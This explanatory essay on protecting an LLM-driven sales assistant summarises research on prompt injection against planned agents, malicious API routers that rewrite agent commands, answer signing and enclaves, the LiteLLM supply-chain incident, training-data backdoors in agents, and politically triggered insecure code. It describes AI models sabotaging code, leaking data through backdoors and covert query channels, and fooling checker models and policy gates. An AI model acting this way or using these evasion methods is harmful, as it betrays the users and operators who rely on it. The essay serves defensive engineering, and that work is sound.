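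### What a fixed plan guarantees

Two recent papers by Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey define what a fixed plan protects against, with proofs checked by computer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares a real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if, for anything it leaks, some message would make the reference agent leak it too.

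Suppose the plan is to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through a planted instruction gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. But if the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent fails the test.

Fixing the plan is not enough in these agents, because the model that reads the text can still call tools and may slip an extra call in between two planned steps. Dongol proves that a *fence* prevents the extra leaks this allows. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, a fence has permanently withdrawn every tool that a planted instruction could call. If the fence comes later, an attacker can act first. The proof covers any plan and a wide range of model behaviour, but it assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one call. Baya gets much the same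 protection by giving no tools to any model that reads the site's content.

The first paper deals only with leaks. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, applies the same comparison to unwanted actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice says:

| The invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
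| --- | --- | --- |
| Is an ordinary invoice | Pays it | Yes |
| Says to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if an invoice named Mallory as the payee |
| Says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because the plan contains one payment |
| Says to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays, then deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing |

An agent that keeps to its plan can't make the extra payment or delete the email. It can still pay Mallory, because the user asked it to pay whoever is named on the invoice.

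Dongol then considers a task from AgentDojo in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. Blocking the payment tool would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from paying the legitimate bill. A rule that allows payments only to the user's known billers would block payments to any other account and still let the agent pay the bill. But it wouldn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent pay a known biller twice.

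Limiting the number of payments would close that gap. Trident's rule for the caterer's invoice allows one payment of at most $5,000, to an account taken from the company's supplier records. The email can then influence only which known supplier is paid and how much, up to the limit. The wholesaler could likewise limit the assistant to one message to the printing firm per request.

A fixed plan can also fail if it relies on a model's answer to control access. Dongol describes a support desk whose plan releases a customer's order details only if a quarantined model confirms that an email contains the right credentials. An attacker who doesn't know the credentials can write an email that gets the model to answer yes without changing the plan, and the same email works for every customer. The fix is to have the model extract the credentials from the email and ordinary code compare them with the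 correct ones. The wholesaler would need to do this if it let customers look up their own orders by email.

Both papers assume that the plan is trustworthy. In the sales assistant, the plan is the generated program, so these proofs give no protection if someone has tampered with the model that wrote it.

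## What protection remains if the supplier or the connection is hostile?

Like Dongol, Chow and colleagues trust the model that writes the plan. They designed Baya to withstand attacks from commenters, reviewers, forum users, sellers and advertisers, and they assume that the companies supplying the models are honest. Willison's two-model design and CaMeL need the same assumption, because whatever the privileged model writes becomes the plan.

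Odersky and colleagues trust much less. They designed TACIT for a hosted model that may be working for the attacker, and they also distrust the agent's own software because a model may have written that too. They trust only the Scala compiler, TACIT's functions, the software that runs the checked code, and a local model. Prasakis likewise treats the AI inside a sandbox as an attacker.

A customer can receive hostile code even from an honest supplier, if someone alters the answer on its way back or has tampered with the model's training data. Researchers have caught altered answers in a real market, and have shown in the laboratory that a small amount of tampered data is enough. A large supplier has little reason to attack a customer itself, because it would be risking its whole business to steal a wholesaler's customer list.

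### Two encrypted connections

A *router* is a service that passes requests and answers between a customer and one or more model suppliers. The wholesaler might use one to reach several suppliers' models through a single account, or to switch models when its usual one is down. Some customers use routers because suppliers restrict access in their region or charge too much there.

If the sales assistant connects directly to its supplier, TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, stops anyone in between from reading or changing the answer. A router splits this into two encrypted connections, one from the wholesaler to the router and one from the router to the supplier. It decrypts everything that arrives on one and encrypts it again for the other. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that routers normally work this way, so a dishonest operator doesn't have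 to break any encryption. The operator can read the question, the schema and any passwords in the request, and can change the returned code. The assistant can't tell whether the supplier wrote the answer it receives.

Routers also form chains. A developer may buy access from a reseller, which buys it from a larger aggregator, which uses a public router to reach the company running the model. The developer chooses only the reseller, but every operator along the way can change the model's answer.

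### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the tests. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent to it. The agent's tasks involved running commands, installing packages and editing files. The researchers let it carry out every instruction that came back through the router, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.

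Liu and colleagues found that 1 of 28 paid routers and 8 of 400 free ones inserted malicious code. They counted a router only if it had changed an instruction so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. The rate is higher for paid routers, but a single case is too little evidence to show that they are worse.

Two of the free routers attacked only under certain conditions. One began attacking only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A company that tested either router with a few dozen Python questions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also sent a limited number of requests, so they may have missed routers that attack under other conditions, and the true number may be higher than nine.

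The researchers also planted passwords in the traffic. Seventeen free routers led to someone using a planted key for Amazon's cloud service, and one led to someone stealing a small amount of cryptocurrency.

The sample represents the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were based on two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues didn't test routers that are sold to large companies or open only by invitation. The results are therefore weak evidence about a service such as Amazon Bedrock, which also stands between customers and models.

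In a separate experiment, the researchers set up badly secured routers as decoys, and other operators began sending their own customers' traffic through them. The researchers observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 401 were running without approval, so a router could have inserted a command and the agent would have run it at once. These users may be less careful than most, since they had ended up on badly secured routers, probably through cheap resellers. But the sales assistant is equally exposed, because its server also runs each script without approval.

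### Signing the answer

The wholesaler can avoid the problem by connecting directly to its supplier. For customers who need a router, Liu and colleagues propose that the supplier sign each answer, using a secret key to compute a signature from the answer's contents. The customer's software would check the signature with the matching public key. If a router changed even a single character of the script, the check would fail and the server could refuse to run it.

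The proposed signature would cover the model's name, the full instruction, and a random number that the customer sends with each request. The random number prevents a router from passing off an old signed answer as new. But the signature would not cover the request itself, so it seems a router could change the manager's question, leave the random number alone, and return a properly signed answer to the altered question.

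*AEX* (Guan, 2026) closes that gap with a signature that covers the request and the answer together. The design also allows for honest routers that need to make changes, such as removing personal details. Each of these routers adds a signed record of its change, and the customer decides which routers' records to accept.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major supplier that signed the instructions its models return. A smaller one signs every response. Guan explains that a signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for an answer, but not which model produced it, whether the supplier added hidden instructions, or whether the supplier is honest. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says that the signature proves the model, the request and the answer are all authentic, which is too strong a claim, at least for the signature alone.

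Users can reasonably doubt which model produced an answer. Zhang and colleagues, whom Guan cites, audited unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and 46% of the access points they checked failed a test of the model's identity.

Signing also doesn't protect secrets, because the router reads the request before the supplier has anything to sign. Xie and colleagues address both problems without the supplier's help. In their router, the part that handles readable text runs in an enclave, a region of the processor that the operator can't look into or change. Before the customer's software sends anything, it checks a hardware-signed fingerprint of the code in the enclave. The enclave then passes the text on unaltered.

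This router blocked all the attacks that Xie and colleagues tried, and added about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages. The design works only if the operator agrees to install it. It also assumes that the supplier and the model can be trusted, so an enclave would still deliver a hostile script that the model wrote.

### What a customer can do alone

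Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that need no help from the supplier or the router. The first, a policy gate, refused commands that download from an unapproved address or install an unapproved package. The second, anomaly screening, scored each instruction by how unusual it looked. The third, a log of every request and answer, does not stop an attack but lets a company find out afterwards what an attacker could have reached.

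| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless instructions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The researchers generated these test cases themselves, and every attack on the gate in them used an address or package that wasn't on its lists. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and used things it already allowed, every attack got past it. The anomaly screening also depended on tolerating many false alarms. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

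A later study used a wider range of attacks. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, wrote 400 harmful instructions and had a router insert them into the work of four coding agents. A list of approved addresses and packages stopped only 31% to 44% of them. The list can catch an instruction only if it uses an unapproved address or package, and a quarter of the 400 introduced bugs, which needn't use either.

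The agents' built-in protections stopped none of the 400. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but that rule is an instruction to the model, and these commands didn't come from the model. Its automatic mode failed as well, although it has a second model that checks risky actions. The checker's questions and verdicts pass through the same router, which can tamper with them too. (Fu and colleagues left out the modes in which a person approves each action.)

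Fu and colleagues then had models they contacted directly do the checking. These caught between 39% and 64% of the harmful instructions, depending on the model and on how well the router had disguised the change. Between 9% and 53% of what they blocked was harmless. A company that uses a model to check code should therefore reach it by a different route from the code, and still expect it to miss many harmful instructions.

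### Forty minutes in March

A company can also run its own router. Many use LiteLLM, an open-source program that holds their access keys for all their suppliers.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. They stayed available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), from the company that first reported the attack, describes a release that stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its own code for security problems. (Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives a different cause, a trick with package names, but the developers' account is probably the better guide.)

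Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container were safe, because it installs a set version of every package and ignores newer releases. The wholesaler could protect itself the same way. Running its own router removes the risk of a dishonest operator, but leaves the wholesaler responsible for a program that attackers have good reason to target.

### A hundred bad examples

A direct connection and a perfect signature don't help if the model itself has a *backdoor*, which makes it behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned training data it takes to create a backdoor. They trained small open models on examples of agents doing tasks. In the poisoned examples, a harmless-looking trigger was followed by an action that sent the user's private details to an outside server.

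For customer service tasks in τ-bench, the training set had about 4,000 examples:

| Poisoned examples | Tasks in which the trained agent leaked data |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 is very steep and may be specific to this model and training set. In the web browsing training set, which had about 45,000 examples, the backdoor first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and worked 99.1% of the time at 454. Larger models were no safer from the customer service backdoor. With 200 poisoned examples, it worked over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but 47% of the time in one with 3 billion.

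Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned agents did their normal tasks about as well as clean ones. When Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models further on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time.

An attacker can compromise a model's training without access to the training data. Developers often collect examples by letting a strong model use websites and tools, then train a smaller model on what it did. The researchers planted instructions in a tool and in web pages that the strong model used. It sometimes obeyed, and its mistakes became training examples. Training on these examples raised the planted text's success rate against the smaller model from 17% to 100% on customer service tasks and from 41% to 92% on web tasks.

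Four detectors screened the training data, and most missed nearly all the poisoned examples. When the researchers had inserted these examples directly, no detector caught more than 7.8%, and the best one also flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer service examples. Screening worked best on examples from poisoned web pages, where a detector called AprielGuard caught 69.3% with no false alarms, leaving more than 370 of 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for a working backdoor. That is plausible but not certain, because the number remaining falls between the 225 examples that had some effect and the 454 that nearly always worked.

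Another method looks for traces of a backdoor inside the model. It caught every attack but flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The wholesaler also couldn't use it on a hosted model.

These experiments mean that a supplier's honesty and a model's good test scores are weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The researchers used small models and controlled the training, so the results don't show that a major supplier has sold a model with a backdoor.

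A backdoor works only when its trigger reaches the model. If the wholesaler's server sends only the question and the schema, a customer can't supply the trigger through the comments box. But an attacker could choose a trigger that the server sends anyway, such as a common column name or a date. If the supplier itself is hostile, it doesn't need a trigger, because it knows whose account each request comes from.

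### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

A model might also write less secure code for some customers than for others. The best-known test of this is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and varied the phrase in its standing instructions that described who the code was for. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the phrase and ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 replies. A second model judged how secure the code was, and it was right in about 91% of the 85 judgements that a person checked.

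Without such a phrase, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each version of the phrase produced only 250 replies, so a figure like 27.2% could easily be off by five percentage points, and the most striking of 121 results is likely to be partly luck. Non-political changes in wording also matter. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that tiny random changes to a request were enough to make coding models write insecure programs.

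CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training on political rules may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. If so, the supplier never intended the flaws, and a promise of good behaviour wouldn't have prevented them.

Flaws of this kind matter most in code that a company keeps. One of the programs in CrowdStrike's tests was a website that let anyone open the administrator's page. The sales assistant runs each script once and throws it away, so a missing login check does no harm there. The risk would be much greater if the wholesaler asked the same model to build its online shop.

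### The four defences against a hostile generator

If the wholesaler's generator is hostile, whether because of its supplier, its training data or a router, the sandbox is the protection weakened least. It doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so a hostile script still has no network connection and no passwords. The attacker does gain some time to prepare, because the assistant's standing instructions may reveal which packages and Python version the sandbox contains. The wholesaler should keep any details the model doesn't need out of those instructions.

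If the supplier or the connection is hostile, a filter that searches the customer notes for planted instructions is useless, but a rule that allows email only to the printing firm works as before. A model that judges the code may still catch hostile code, as long as that model comes from a different supplier over a different connection.

Sending only the schema no longer keeps hostile content out of the code, but it does limit what the attacker learns. The attacker now has everything in the request, and a schema is far less valuable to them than rows of customer records.

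For the same reason, the server has to limit what it sends back. A customer can't hide instructions in fixed replies such as "unknown column" and "no rows", but a hostile generator can use them to read the database. It could write a query that finds rows only if a certain customer's orders exceed some amount, so "no rows" would reveal that they don't. With 16 possible replies, each program could reveal only up to 4 bits, but the generator writes a new program for every question. The server can close this channel by reporting only errors that it finds before it reads any data, such as "unknown column", which depends only on the schema.

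TACIT was designed for this situation, and its wrappers work no matter who wrote the program. But Odersky and colleagues tested it with ordinary commercial models given malicious requests, which is an easier test than using a model trained to find holes in the compiler.

A direct connection, a sandbox without a network, a read-only login and fixed rules about email would therefore protect the wholesaler's data from most of what a hostile generator could do. All four are available now, and the company can use them without deciding whether it trusts its supplier.

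### A missing equals sign

The manager asked for sales since July, and the correct query contains the line `WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'`. Suppose the generator returns this instead:

```
WHERE o.order_date > '2026-07-01'
```

The query now leaves out every order placed on 1 July. A large customer that placed its biggest order that day may drop out of the top twenty, and the manager may decide that it no longer deserves a discount.

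None of the four defences catches this. The query reads only permitted tables and changes nothing, so the database and the policy gate allow it. The missing orders never reach the sandbox. The model didn't need any customer's data to make the change. TACIT's compiler treats SQL as plain text. Neither TACIT nor Baya is designed to catch wrong answers.

An honest model could make the same mistake, so a manager who found it couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. A hostile model could also plant such a mistake easily. *Beware EviLLM* reports that two models wrote code with security flaws after very little persuasion, and such flaws are harder to hide than a wrong date.

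Few attackers would go to such trouble over a sales chart. The danger grows when somebody profits from a particular wrong answer, for example if the assistant also compares suppliers' bids or recommends credit limits. The wholesaler then needs to check the answers as well. It could have a second supplier's model write a query for the same question, run both queries and compare the results. This would catch a change that only one model had made. It would also raise false alarms, because two uncompromised models may interpret "largest" differently, and it would miss a mistake that both models made.

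When an expensive decision depends on a figure, the company's own staff can write and test the query once. The generator would then fill in only the region and the dates, and the server could print both above the chart so the manager could see if either was wrong.
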